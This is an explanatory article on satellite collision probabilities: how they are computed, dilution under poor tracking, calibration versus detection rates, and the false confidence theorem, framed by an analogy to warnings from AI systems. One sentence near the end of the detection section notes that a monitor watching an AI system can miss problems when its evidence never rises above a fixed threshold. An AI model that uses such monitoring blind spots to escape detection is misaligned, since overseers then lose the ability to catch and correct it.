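# How operators misread risk probabilities, and what this means for warnings from AI systems

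## What a collision warning says and what calibration means

Satellite operators regularly receive warnings that one of their spacecraft may hit another object in orbit. Each warning carries a collision probability (Pc), the computed chance that the two objects will pass closer than their combined radius. The operator, the person or team in charge of the satellite, has to decide whether to move it. Even when the probability is accurate, the operator can decide badly. They may treat a very small probability as zero, or pay little attention to a warning because so many earlier ones were not followed by a collision. People who oversee AI systems have a similar decision to make when a system warns them of possible harm.

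Suppose a company operates an imaging satellite about 600 km above the Earth. On Monday it receives a message about a piece of debris that will cross the satellite's path later in the week. The predicted miss distance is 500 meters, the collision probability is 1 in 20,000, and the company has two days to decide whether to move the satellite.

*Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman) describes how analysts calculate such a figure from tracking data. They combine the uncertainties in the two objects' positions into one cloud of possible relative positions, which is densest at the predicted one and thins outward following a normal distribution. A table of numbers called the covariance matrix records the cloud's size and shape. The analysts then take the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity, where any collision would happen,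 and draw in it a circle whose radius R is the sum of the two objects' radii. The collision probability is the share of the cloud inside the circle. In the example, the satellite is treated as having a radius of 5 meters and the debris a radius of 1 meter, so R is 6 meters. The position uncertainty S, the standard deviation of the predicted distance between the objects, is 300 meters in each direction across the plane. About 0.005% of the cloud, or 1 part in 20,000, falls inside the circle.

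The miss distance alone would be a poor guide. With S at 20 meters, the same 500-meter pass would be practically harmless. Operators once judged passes by distance, but Hejduk and colleagues explain that nobody can say what distance is too close without knowing how uncertain the positions are.

### The conjunction message

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between a satellite and another object in orbit. In its handbook on collision avoidance, NASA (2026) divides the handling of conjunctions into three steps: finding them, judging the risk, and reducing it if necessary. The US military does the first step for most operators for free. Its 19th Space Defense Squadron compares the paths of active satellites with a catalog of tracked objects one to three times a day and posts the results on space-track.org as conjunction data messages. The squadron does not judge the risk, so operators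 do that themselves or hire someone to do it.

The Office of Space Commerce, part of the US Department of Commerce, is building a civilian service to take over this work, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (Office of Space Commerce, 2026) reports that 94 organizations with more than 15,635 satellites were using TraCSS in December 2026. They were still pilot users. In August, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) had reported that budget uncertainty was delaying the full service. There are also private services. SpaceX has expanded Stargaze, its free safety service for commercial operators (SatNews, *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators*, 2026). An operator may therefore receive two warnings about the same pass, but these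 may not be independent evidence because, as NASA points out, many commercial services use the military's data.

A message goes out whenever another object enters a box around the satellite's predicted position. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026) gives the box's dimensions as 0.4 km vertically, 25 km along the orbit and 25 km across it for a satellite whose lowest altitude is between 500 and 750 km. A box that size catches many passes that pose no real danger, so the operator has to pick out the few that do.

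*Conjunction Data Message (CDM) Specification for Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS)* (Wolff, Poster and colleagues, 2025) lists the message's fields, with sample values. The message gives the time of closest approach, the miss distance (437 meters in the sample), the relative speed (about 15 km per second), the collision probability (0.000003656957) and the covariance matrices for both objects. Other fields describe evidence quality, meaning how much case-specific information the probability is based on: the number of observations used to calculate each object's orbit, the approximate time of the last one, and whether the uncertainty is a calculated value or a default. The message also gives the operators' telephone numbers and email addresses and indicates whether each object can maneuver.

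Two of these fields show how little an operator can learn from the probability alone. One gives a maximum collision probability, which analysts find by varying the uncertainty. In the sample it is 0.00124, about 340 times the stated probability. The other records whether the event is affected by dilution, the fall in collision probability as position uncertainty grows past a certain point.

The seven significant digits of the sample probability can also mislead. If an operator has not supplied an object's size, TraCSS assumes a radius of 5 meters for a satellite, 3 for a rocket body and 1 for other debris. The collision probability grows roughly with the square of the combined radius, so if the true combined radius is half the assumed one, the true probability is about a quarter of the stated one. The Office of Space Commerce warns operators that the defaults may overstate the risk.

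### How the warning changes and what a maneuver costs

Hejduk and colleagues report that analysts usually discover a conjunction about seven days ahead and revise the prediction several times a day. The routine TraCSS screenings run six times a day. They cover the next five days for satellites in low orbits, or seven if the operator has supplied the satellite's planned path, and the next ten days for satellites in higher orbits.

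As the closest approach nears, the prediction has less time to drift and new tracking usually arrives, so S shrinks. If the objects are going to miss, the collision probability typically rises modestly and then falls steeply. In the rare case that they are on a collision course, it keeps rising toward 1. Real probabilities change less smoothly, because each batch of tracking also shifts the predicted miss distance. Suppose Tuesday's tracking in the example halves S to 150 meters. If the predicted miss stays at 500 meters, the probability drops to about 1 in 320,000. If the predicted miss also halves, to 250 meters, the probability rises to 1 in 5,000.

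The operator cannot get more data on demand. Most of the military's radars and telescopes have other duties that can take priority, and weather or an equipment fault may prevent an observation. The operator also has to decide by what NASA calls the maneuver commitment point, the last moment that leaves enough time to carry out a maneuver. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* that operators typically make the final decision just hours before closest approach.

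The same evidence can therefore call for different actions depending on how much time remains before the encounter. In *Treatment of Epistemic Uncertainty in Conjunction Analysis with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Sanchez, Vasile and colleagues (2024) classify conjunctions by risk, uncertainty and time remaining. When the risk looks high but the data are uncertain and time remains, they advise getting more measurements. If the data are better and time still remains, the operator should prepare a maneuver but not yet fly it. Close to the encounter, a well-supported high risk requires a maneuver, and they recommend one even when the data are still uncertain, because there is no time left to improve them.

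Moving the satellite also has drawbacks. Hejduk and colleagues mention stuck thrusters, other mechanical failures, and the gap in scientific data until the satellite is back in its normal orbit. The new path may also bring the satellite close to something else, so the operator has to screen the path first. If the other object is a working satellite, its operator may be planning to move it too, and two uncoordinated maneuvers can put the satellites on a worse course than if neither had moved.

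A late maneuver has to be larger than an early one to have the same effect. But NASA notes that most conjunctions fade to a low risk before closest approach, so an operator who waits will often find that no maneuver is necessary. Operators face this choice constantly. Tsyrulneva (2026), in *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia*, counts more than 14,000 satellites and about 40,000 tracked pieces of debris larger than 10 cm. She cites SpaceX's report that its Starlink satellites made nearly 50,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2024.

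### Calibration, discrimination and usefulness

Forecasts are calibrated if events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it cannot be judged from a single one. The debris in the example will hit or miss, and neither outcome would show that 1 in 20,000 was the right probability.

The table below compares three imaginary forecasters who assess the same 100,000 conjunctions, of which 100 end in collision. This rate is far higher than the real one so that the counts are easy to read.

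| Forecaster | Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Collisions | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 80 | 1 in 100 |
| Sorter | 1 in 1,000 | 12,000 | 12 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sorter | 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Exaggerator | 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 80 | 1 in 100 |
| Exaggerator | 1 in 100 | 12,000 | 12 | 1 in 1,000 |
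| Exaggerator | 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | 8 | 1 in 10,000 |

The base rate is how often the event happens across all cases, here 1 in 1,000. The base-rate forecaster gives that figure every time without looking at any tracking data, and is perfectly calibrated. The figure might help an insurer price a whole fleet, but it is useless to an operator deciding which satellite to move, because it is the same for all of them.

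The base-rate forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. The sorter has this ability, since 80 of the 100 collisions fall among the 8% of conjunctions it rated most dangerous. The exaggerator discriminates just as well because it ranks the cases in the same order, but its probabilities are all ten times too high. Anyone who knew this could correct them by dividing by ten. No such correction would help the base-rate forecaster, because it gives every conjunction the same probability.

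An operator needs a threshold, a probability above which to act, to turn a forecast into a decision. A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event, and a missed event is one that the operator did not act to prevent. For Elkantassi and colleagues, a false alarm is an unnecessary maneuver, and a missed event, which they call a missed detection, is a collision that no maneuver was made to prevent. With a threshold of 1 in 200, an operator who relies on the sorter maneuvers 8,000 times, prevents 80 collisions and misses 20. The other 7,920 maneuvers, 99% of the total, are false alarms, even though the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A high rate of false alarms therefore does not prove that the probabilities are wrong. When an event is rare and very damaging, acting in time to prevent it may mean accepting many false alarms.

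With the same threshold, the exaggerator's figures lead to 20,000 maneuvers, of which 92 prevent collisions and 19,908 are responses to false alarms. The base-rate forecaster's figures lead to no maneuvers, so all 100 collisions happen. Lowering the threshold below 1 in 1,000 for this forecaster would only make the operator maneuver every time.

A forecast can be calibrated and discriminating and still be useless for a decision because it doesn't change what the operator does. If the operator's threshold were 1 in 50, even the sorter's highest figure would fall below it, and the operator wouldn't move any satellites. Most real operators use a threshold of 1 in 10,000, so they wouldn't move the imaging satellite on the basis of its 1 in 20,000 message alone. Whether a threshold is sensible depends on how much would be lost by maneuvering and how much a collision would destroy, and the table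 gives neither figure. A forecast that becomes sharp only after the maneuver commitment point also comes too late to use.

### Why satellites are an instructive case

A conjunction message gives the probability of a collision and much of the evidence for it. In many other fields a warning is a color, a siren or the word "likely", and it is hard to tell afterwards what probability its author had in mind. A collision can destroy a working satellite and scatter debris that endangers others for years, as happened in 2009 when the communications satellite Iridium 33 hit the defunct Russian satellite Cosmos 2251.

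Such collisions are so rare that operators get almost no feedback. An operator who received one warning a week, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of collision, and never moved the satellite would wait 385 years on average for a collision. Even ruling out a true chance of 1 in 2,000, ten times the stated figure, with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 warnings without a collision, or 115 years. Maneuvers reduce this feedback further, because once the satellite has moved, nobody sees how the original pass would have ended.

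Pooling records from many missions is only of limited help in checking whether collision probabilities are calibrated. Elkantassi and colleagues started with 812,632 message records supplied by NASA and, for each encounter, kept only the one closest to 12 hours beforehand, which left 76,225. Even if every one of those had carried a probability of 1 in 20,000, calibrated forecasts would imply only about four collisions, too few to check the probabilities precisely. Hejduk and colleagues write that car safety regulators can study years of field data on a device before making it compulsory, whereas satellite policy has to rely more on studies and simulations.

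So the operator with the message about the debris will decide without having learned from experience what 1 in 20,000 means. Even if the figure is exactly right, it doesn't show how much tracking it is based on, whether better data will come before the deadline, or what a maneuver would put at risk. Some of that information is elsewhere in the message, and the operator has to supply the rest. For satellite warnings, and any others that include a probability, the practical question is what information must come with the number for a person to act well on it.

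## Why poor tracking data lower the collision probability

Worse tracking can make a conjunction look safer even though neither object has changed course. This effect, called dilution, follows from how analysts calculate the probability.

### The calculation

Analysts first combine the uncertainties in the two objects' positions. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) adds the two covariance matrices and subtracts any errors the two predictions share, because a shared error shifts both objects together and leaves the distance between them unchanged. In practice, analysts usually assume there are no shared errors and just add the matrices. A covariance matrix holds squared uncertainties, so if the satellite's position is uncertain by 20 meters and the debris's by 140 meters, the combined uncertainty, S, is √(20² + 140²), or 141 meters.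 Nearly all of that comes from the debris. This is typical, as *Approaches to Evaluating Probability of Collision Uncertainty* (Hejduk and Johnson) notes, because the other object's position is usually much less certain than the satellite's own.

The objects usually pass each other at several kilometers per second, so their relative motion during the encounter is almost a straight line. An error along that line changes when they pass but not how close they come. Analysts can therefore ignore it and reduce the problem from three dimensions to two by working in the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity, where the cloud of possible positions becomes an ellipse.

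Finally, they add up the density of the cloud over the circle of radius R. Alfano, in *Review of Conjunction Probability Methods for Short-term Encounters*, gives the integral:

Pc = 1/(2π·σx·σy) · ∬ exp{−½[(x − xm)²/σx² + (y − ym)²/σy²]} dx dy, over the circle x² + y² ≤ R²

Here σx and σy are the standard deviations along the two axes of the ellipse, and xm and ym are the components of the predicted miss. Alfano tested four common numerical methods for evaluating the integral on about 60,000 cases, and they were typically accurate to two or more significant figures. A badly wrong collision probability is therefore much more likely to come from the inputs or the assumptions than from the integration.

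A simpler formula shows where dilution comes from. Suppose that the uncertainty is the same in both directions, so that σx and σy both equal S, and that R is much smaller than S. The density then hardly varies across the circle, and the integral is close to the density at the circle's center times the circle's area. If D is the predicted miss distance, the density there is exp(−D²/2S²)/(2πS²). Multiplying by the area, πR², gives:

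Pc ≈ (R²/2S²) · exp(−D²/2S²)

### How the probability rises and falls with uncertainty

The factor R²/2S² is the probability the operator would get if the predicted miss distance were zero. It falls as S grows, because the cloud spreads over a larger area and less of it lies inside the circle. The factor exp(−D²/2S²) lowers that probability to account for the predicted miss. It rises toward 1 as S grows, because a poor prediction is weaker evidence of a miss. The table shows both effects for a combined radius of 10 meters and a predicted miss distance of 200 meters.

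| Position uncertainty S (meters) | Pc if the predicted miss were zero (per million) | Reduction due to the 200-meter miss | Pc (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2% | 49 |
| 500 | 200 | 8% | 185 |
| 250 | 800 | 27% | 581 |
| 141 | 2,500 | 63% | 920 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 86% | 677 |
| 70 | 10,200 | 98% | 172 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 99.97% | 7 |

The collision probability is about 7 in a million when S is 50 meters, 900 in a million when it is 141 meters and 50 in a million when it is 1,000 meters. The approximation is close even at 50 meters, where the full integral gives 7.2 in a million instead of 6.7. An operator who uses the common threshold of 100 in a million would move the satellite when S is 141 meters, but not when it is 50 or 1,000 meters.

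The position of the peak follows from the logarithm of the formula:

ln Pc = ln(R²/2) − 2 ln S − D²/2S²

The derivative of the log probability with respect to S is −2/S + D²/S³, which is zero when S = D/√2. The derivative is positive for smaller S and negative for larger S, so the probability peaks there. When D is 200 meters, the peak is at S = 141 meters. Substituting S = D/√2 into the probability gives a peak value of about 0.37·(R/D)², which depends only on the ratio of the combined radius to the miss distance.

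For the imaging satellite in the earlier example, with R at 6 meters and D at 500 meters, the collision probability peaks at about 1 in 19,000, when S is 354 meters. The stated probability was 1 in 20,000, so a change in S alone could hardly raise it. The predicted miss distance would have to shrink for the probability to exceed 1 in 10,000.

Balch and colleagues explain that dilution would occur even if the errors did not follow a bell curve. The two satellites' combined size is fixed, so if their possible positions spread out far enough, only a small share of those positions would result in a collision. A different error distribution would move the peak in collision probability, but the probability would still fall as uncertainty grew beyond that peak.

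### Why the two low values mean different things

*Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) traces the idea of dilution to a 2005 paper by Alfano. Alfano pointed out that a collision probability can be low because the uncertainties are very small, so the predicted miss distance is close to the real one. It can also be low because the uncertainties are very large, so the real miss distance could take a huge range of values, only a few of which are small enough for a collision.

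The factor exp(−D²/2S²) is the chance that tracking errors would make two objects heading for a direct hit appear to miss by D or more. When S is 50 meters, a direct hit would look like a miss of at least 200 meters only about once in 3,000 times, so a predicted 200-meter miss is strong evidence that the objects will miss. When S is 1,000 meters, a direct hit would look that way 98% of the time, so the same prediction is almost worthless as evidence. The probability is then low mainly because the cloud is kilometers wide and the satellite is small.

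Hejduk and colleagues compare this to finding two cars in a large parking lot. If we know that the cars are near opposite sides, we can be confident that they aren't next to each other. If we know only that both are somewhere in the lot, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but only because most pairs of cars aren't. Better information might quickly show that these two are side by side.

An operator can't distinguish these situations by the probability alone. In the example, an S of about 60 meters gives the same 5 in 100,000 as an S of 1,000 meters. If both probabilities were calibrated and the operator had to decide at once, the chance of a collision would be the same. But more tracking would change the two probabilities very differently. If S halved and the predicted miss stayed at 200 meters, the probability would drop practically to zero if S had been 60 meters, and nearly quadruple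 if it had been 1,000.

Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, show that the predicted miss distance tends to exceed the true one, because errors in either direction across the plane add to the distance. For a direct hit, the predicted miss has a root-mean-square value of √2·S. When S is 141 meters, that is about 200 meters, which is the predicted miss in the example. The probability therefore peaks when the predicted miss is about what tracking errors would typically produce if the objects were going to collide.

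The satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009. Kelso's *Analysis of the Iridium 33 Cosmos 2251 Collision* reports that on the day of the collision, SOCRATES, a service that lists predicted close approaches, predicted that they would miss each other by 584 meters. That day's list included at least one closer approach.

Researchers disagree about whether dilution is a defect. Balch and colleagues accept the mathematics but object to using it to judge collision risk. They give an example in which greater uncertainty does make satellites safer. Two satellites will collide unless the operator acts, and the operator can only fire a badly controlled thruster that pushes one of them in a random direction. A stronger push makes a collision less likely. In a conjunction, however, the uncertainty is usually in the measurements, not the motion. Two satellites on a collision course are no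 safer after someone recalculates their paths from worse data. Balch and colleagues use the term "false confidence" for the resulting belief that the satellites are safe.

The peak can also serve as an accuracy requirement, as in Analytical Graphics' *Method for determining maximum conjunction probability of rectangular-shaped objects*, a patent that draws on Alfano's work. For a predicted miss of 200 meters and equal uncertainties, an operator could take a low probability as a sign of low risk only if S were below 141 meters. Above that limit, the patent recommends getting better data and recalculating.

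Hejduk and Snow measured how common dilution was in the messages that NASA's conjunction team received from October 2018 to December 2023. A day before closest approach, about 6% of conjunctions were diluted for satellites whose lowest altitude was between 600 and 800 km, and about 11% for those between 350 and 500 km, where air drag makes orbits harder to predict. Most of the diluted conjunctions made no difference to the decision. But some had a stated probability below the threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a peak probability above it. Each satellite in the higher group had about one of these a year, and each in the lower group had three or four. In the higher group, they were about as common as conjunctions with a stated probability above the threshold.

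### How the probability changes as data arrive

The table above, read from top to bottom, is also a rough timeline of a harmless conjunction. Balch and colleagues write that position uncertainties are usually hundreds of meters and can reach kilometers more than a week ahead. A newly discovered conjunction therefore often starts near the top of the table, with a low, diluted probability. As S shrinks, the probability in the example rises almost 19-fold, from 49 to 920 in a million, and then falls to 7. The predicted miss was 200 meters throughout, so the rise came entirely from better data, though an operator could easily mistake it for growing danger.

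If the predicted miss had been zero throughout, the probability would have followed the second column. At an S of 141 meters, the two cases are still hard to tell apart, at 920 and 2,500 in a million. At 50 meters, they are 7 and 20,000 in a million. The drop in probability that indicates a miss comes only after the peak, and by then the maneuver commitment point may have passed. Even for a predicted direct hit, the probability would not pass 50% until S fell below about 8.5 meters, which is less than the combined radius.

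An impact probability can climb alarmingly as observations come in and then decline. Carpenter and colleagues cite the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent public example. But the probability doesn't always decline before the objects pass each other. The collision probability for NASA's TIMED satellite, which cannot maneuver, and the defunct satellite Cosmos 2221 kept rising to high levels until their closest approach, though they did not collide.

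Updates also shift the predicted miss distance, so in a real conjunction the probability may fall without first rising to a peak. If an update halved S from 1,000 to 500 meters but moved the predicted miss from 200 to 1,500 meters, the probability would fall from 49 in a million to about 2 in a million.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The calculation depends on S being right. A covariance is realistic if the actual errors are as large as it implies. Hejduk and Johnson describe how analysts can check this by reconstructing a tracked object's past orbit from later observations, comparing it with the predicted orbit, and dividing each squared error by what the covariance implied. If the covariance is realistic and the errors are normally distributed in three dimensions, the results should follow a chi-squared distribution with an average of 3.

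In the worked example, 80% of the results should have been below 4.61, but the value that 80% fell below was actually 7.5. The covariance was thus too small by a factor of about 1.6, and S by a factor of about 1.27. If the stated S in the table's example were 50 meters and the true one 1.27 times as large, the correct probability would be 88 in a million instead of 7. With a stated S of 1,000 meters, the same correction would lower the probability from 49 to 30 in a million. A covariance that is too small does the most harm when S is below its value at the curve's peak, in what analysts call the robust region.

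Hejduk and Snow write that poorly chosen data intervals, questionable tracking and bad space weather forecasts all add errors that the covariance does not fully reflect. The French space agency's software lets operators see how much this could matter by recalculating the probability with both covariances scaled up and down. In the past, the scaling factors ranged from 0.2 to 5. In one case from Hejduk and Johnson, the stated probability was 5 in 10,000, but doubling either object's covariance raised it above 1 in 1,000.

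The errors may also not follow a bell curve. This matters most when S is small, because the probability then depends on the thin outer part of the cloud. For example, if one prediction in ten is three times as uncertain as stated, and the operator can't tell which, the average probability at a stated S of 50 meters would be 97 in a million, about 14 times the figure in the table. Over a long forecast, the cloud can also bend along the curved orbit, so an ellipse no longer describes it well.

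Even a normal cloud is rarely circular. *How long can you trust a Starlink TLE?* (2026), which tests predictions made from the standard public format for orbit data, finds that most of the error lies along the satellite's path. A satellite at 550 km covers a kilometer in about 0.13 seconds, so a small timing error becomes a large position error. Suppose the uncertainty in the plane of the encounter is 500 meters in one direction and 40 meters in the other, which covers the same area as 141 meters in both. A predicted miss of 200 meters gives a probability of about 1 in 430 if it lies along the long axis, but about 1 in 100 million if it lies along the short axis. The simple formula helps explain dilution, but an operator needs the full integral and the full covariance.

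Other simplifications concern the objects and their motion. A sphere around the Hubble Space Telescope has a radius of 8.1 meters, but Hejduk and Johnson calculate that a circle with the same area as the telescope's median outline would have a radius of 4.3 meters. Using the sphere would overstate the probability of a collision with a tiny piece of debris by a factor of about 3.5. The assumption of a brief, straight-line encounter can fail for satellites that share nearly the same orbit and drift slowly past each other. In *SSA positional and dimensional accuracy requirements for Space Traffic Coordination and Management*, Alfano, Oltrogge and Arona list six problems that can each change the probability by several orders of magnitude, including problems with shape, size, relative motion and covariance. Another is an unexpected maneuver by either object, after which the predicted path no longer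 applies.

Air density is often the hardest thing to predict for satellites in low orbits. Parker and Linares (2024), in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, studied the largest geomagnetic storm in over 20 years. Particles from the Sun heated the upper atmosphere, which expanded and slowed satellites down. In a standard model, the air at 400 km became up to six times as dense in 12 hours. One satellite that had been losing 38 meters of altitude a day began losing 180. Official forecasts made only a day ahead still greatly underestimated the storm.

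Storms like this can put predicted positions off by several kilometers within a day. If the covariance dates from before the storm, an S of 50 meters and a probability of 7 in a million are almost useless for judging the real risk. After losing altitude in this storm, thousands of satellites, most of them Starlinks, fired their thrusters to climb back, so nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit were maneuvering at once. Parker and Linares conclude that the drag and the maneuvers together made it very difficult or impossible to identify conjunctions during the storm and for days afterwards.

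## How calibrated probabilities can still miss most collisions

Suppose that over many years a fleet's operators receive warnings about 1,010,000 conjunctions. In a million of these, the tracking is poor and each has a collision probability of 5 in 100,000. In the other 10,000, the tracking is good and each has a collision probability of 1 in 1,000. These probabilities are calibrated, so if nobody maneuvers, 60 conjunctions end in collision.

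| Tracking | Conjunctions | Stated probability | Collisions if nobody maneuvers | Collisions prevented at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1,000,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Good | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,010,000 | | 60 | 10 |

With the common threshold of 1 in 10,000, the operators move the satellite in all 10,000 well-tracked cases and in none of the others. They prevent 10 of the 60 collisions. The other 50 happen after messages with probabilities below the threshold, although nobody made a mistake in the calculations.

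An operator can miss collisions even when the probabilities are well calibrated. The probability of detection (Pd) is the fraction of real impending collisions whose computed probability exceeds the threshold at which the operator acts. In the example, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but Pd is 17%.

The threshold may be right even though the detection rate is low. To prevent the other 50 collisions, the operators would have to maneuver a million more times. That is 20,000 maneuvers per collision, compared with 1,000 in the well-tracked group, and the operators might reasonably decide that it is too many.

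Poor tracking also limits how high the collision probability can go. The probability is highest when the predicted miss distance is zero, and is then about R²/2S², where R is the combined radius and S is the position uncertainty. If R is 10 meters and S is 1,000 meters, the maximum is 5 in 100,000. The million poorly tracked conjunctions could all be of this kind, in which case even a predicted direct hit would not trigger a maneuver. Balch and colleagues point out that when S is ten times R, an analyst will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss, regardless of the tracking data. They add that ratios of S to R above ten are normal in conjunction analysis.

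### The chance of detecting a direct hit

A short derivation gives Pd for two objects that are heading for a direct hit. It starts from the approximate formula for the collision probability, in which the exponential factor is also the chance that tracking errors make a direct hit look like a miss of D or more:

Pc ≈ (R²/2S²) · exp(−D²/2S²)

The operator acts if Pc is above the threshold T, which happens when

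exp(−D²/2S²) > 2T·S²/R²

For a direct hit, the left-hand side is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It falls below 0.3, for example, when D exceeds a certain distance, and the chance of that is exactly 0.3. The chance that it falls below 2T·S²/R² is therefore 2T·S²/R², and the operator misses the collision that often. This gives:

Pd ≈ 1 − 2T·S²/R²

When the right-hand side is negative, Pd is zero. If the uncertainty differs between the two axes of the ellipse, S² becomes σx·σy. Morris, Hejduk and Newman give the formula in this form in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* and credit it to Sweetser and three co-authors. An earlier conference abstract, *Quantitative Assessment of a Threshold for Risk Mitigation Actions* (2019), announced an algorithm for estimating how much risk an operator removes with a given threshold.

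For a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA's conjunction team once used to mark high-risk events, the formula gives a Pd of 91.2% when S is ten times R and 64.8% when S is twenty times R. Balch and colleagues calculated the same percentages. In the formula, Pd reaches zero at an S/R of 33.71, close to their figure of 33.74. For a combined radius of 5 meters, the team could not have detected any collision at this threshold until S fell below about 170 meters. A glancing collision, in which the objects barely touch, is almost as easy to detect as a direct hit, with a Pd of 91.1% when S/R is 10.

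Carpenter and colleagues provide a second check. They simulated 10,000 predictions for a direct hit with S at 100 meters and R at 10 meters. The collision probability was below 1 in 10,000 in 2% of them, the share the formula implies. An operator who took the threshold to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly dismissing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

The table shows how Pd depends on the threshold and the tracking.

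| Threshold | S/R = 10 | S/R = 20 | S/R = 50 | S/R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 4.4 in 10,000 | 91% | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 92% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 95% | 80% |

The imaging satellite described earlier had an S of 300 meters and an R of 6 meters, a ratio of 50. If the debris had been heading straight for it, the probability in Monday's message would have had only a 50% chance of exceeding 1 in 10,000. Halving S to 150 meters would have raised that chance to 87.5%.

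These figures assume that the covariance is realistic. If it is too small by a factor of 1.6, as in the previous section's worked example, the operator misses about 9% of direct hits instead of 2% at a stated S/R of 10 and a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

Balch and colleagues conclude that operators cannot detect collisions with consistent reliability using a single threshold. To detect 99% of direct hits, an operator would need a threshold of 1 in 20,000 when S/R is 10 and 1 in 2 million when it is 100. Some proposed rules, based on p-values or uncertainty ellipses, in effect lower the threshold as S/R rises, but they require many more maneuvers. A monitor watching an AI system can have the same problem, with too little evidence to raise its estimate above a fixed threshold.

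### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that missed collisions result from a general defect in using probabilities to describe ignorance about a fixed fact. They call this defect false confidence. A method has it if, for any level of belief and any frequency below 100%, there is some false proposition to which the method assigns at least that much belief at least that often. Their false confidence theorem proves that every method that spreads its belief over the possible values as an ordinary bounded probability density has this defect.

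In symbols, let θ be the true value of the unknown quantity, such as the position of the debris relative to the satellite at closest approach. Let Bel(A) be the probability that the method gives, after seeing the data, to the proposition that θ lies in the set A. Then for any θ, and for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ such that

Pr[Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α] ≥ p

The outer probability refers to repeated draws of the tracking data while θ stays the same.

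The proof takes only a few lines:

1. The density has a highest value for each set of data. Choose a number η large enough that this highest value is at most η with probability p or more.
2. Draw a region B around the true value, small enough that its volume is α/η.
3. Whenever the density is nowhere above η, the probability inside B is at most η times α/η, which is α.
4. Probabilities add up to 1, so the region outside B gets at least 1 − α. But the true value is inside B, so the method has given a probability of at least 1 − α to something false.

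Suppose a conjunction has an S of 1,000 meters and α is 1 in 10,000. The density peaks at 1/(2πS²) at the center of the cloud, whatever the predicted miss, so B can be a circle with a radius of S·√(2α), or 14 meters. If this circle is centered on the point where the debris will really pass, the standard calculation will always give a probability of at least 99.99% to the false claim that the debris will pass outside it. If the debris is heading for the center of a satellite and R is less than 14 meters, the whole collision circle fits inside B. The collision probability then can't exceed 1 in 10,000, so Pd is zero at that threshold.

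### What the theorem does and does not show

Bayesians treat a probability as how strongly someone should believe something given the evidence, so they can accept the proof and still deny that it reveals a defect. Suppose we know nothing about a stranger's birthday. For any date we pick, we should be about 99.7% sure that the stranger was not born on it. This confidence is misplaced for one of the 365 dates, and it would be misplaced every time we repeated the exercise with the same stranger. But nobody would conclude that we should be less sure about each date. Similarly, the region B in the theorem is defined using the true answer, which nobody has when making the forecast.

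Applied to satellites, the Bayesian reply is that a low collision probability is correct when we know little, because most passes are misses. In the constructed example, someone who is 99.995% sure of a miss in each of a million poorly tracked conjunctions is right about the 999,950 misses but wrong about all 50 collisions, as the theorem would lead us to expect. False confidence can therefore occur with perfect calibration, so the theorem alone can't show that collision probabilities are too low. Balch and colleagues write that false confidence causes "a severe and persistent underestimation of collision risk exposure". That fairly describes how little warning an operator gets before a real collision, but it doesn't mean that more conjunctions end in collision than the stated probabilities imply.

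The theorem also does not show that false confidence matters in every application. It holds for any amount of data, but more data can make B too small to matter. With S at 10 meters, the circle in the example would have a radius of 14 centimeters. Balch and colleagues say that analysts must check case by case whether the affected propositions are of practical interest. In a conjunction they often are, because the size of the satellite fixes the collision circle in advance, and S is often so large that this circle receives very little probability wherever the cloud is centered. In the birthday example, no date is singled out in advance like this unless one particular date would be a disaster.

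Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, attribute the problem to how the standard method behaves in repeated use. They simulated objects that would only just collide, with a true miss distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2. As the tracking errors grew, the standard method gave a miss an increasingly high probability. They prefer a confidence distribution, which looks like a probability distribution for the miss distance but is built to have set error rates. In their simulation, it gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only about 5% of the time, however poor the tracking. In one example, with a predicted miss distance of 5 and an S of 2.5, it gave 22% confidence in a collision, while the standard method gave a probability of about 5%.

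In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied that the theorem applies to confidence distributions too. They simulated a true miss distance of 2 and considered the false proposition that it was either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. The confidence distribution tended to give this proposition high confidence. But they conceded that a satellite operator only needs to know whether the miss distance is below a certain value, and that confidence distributions are reliable for questions of that form. They left open which kinds of propositions suffer from false confidence in general.

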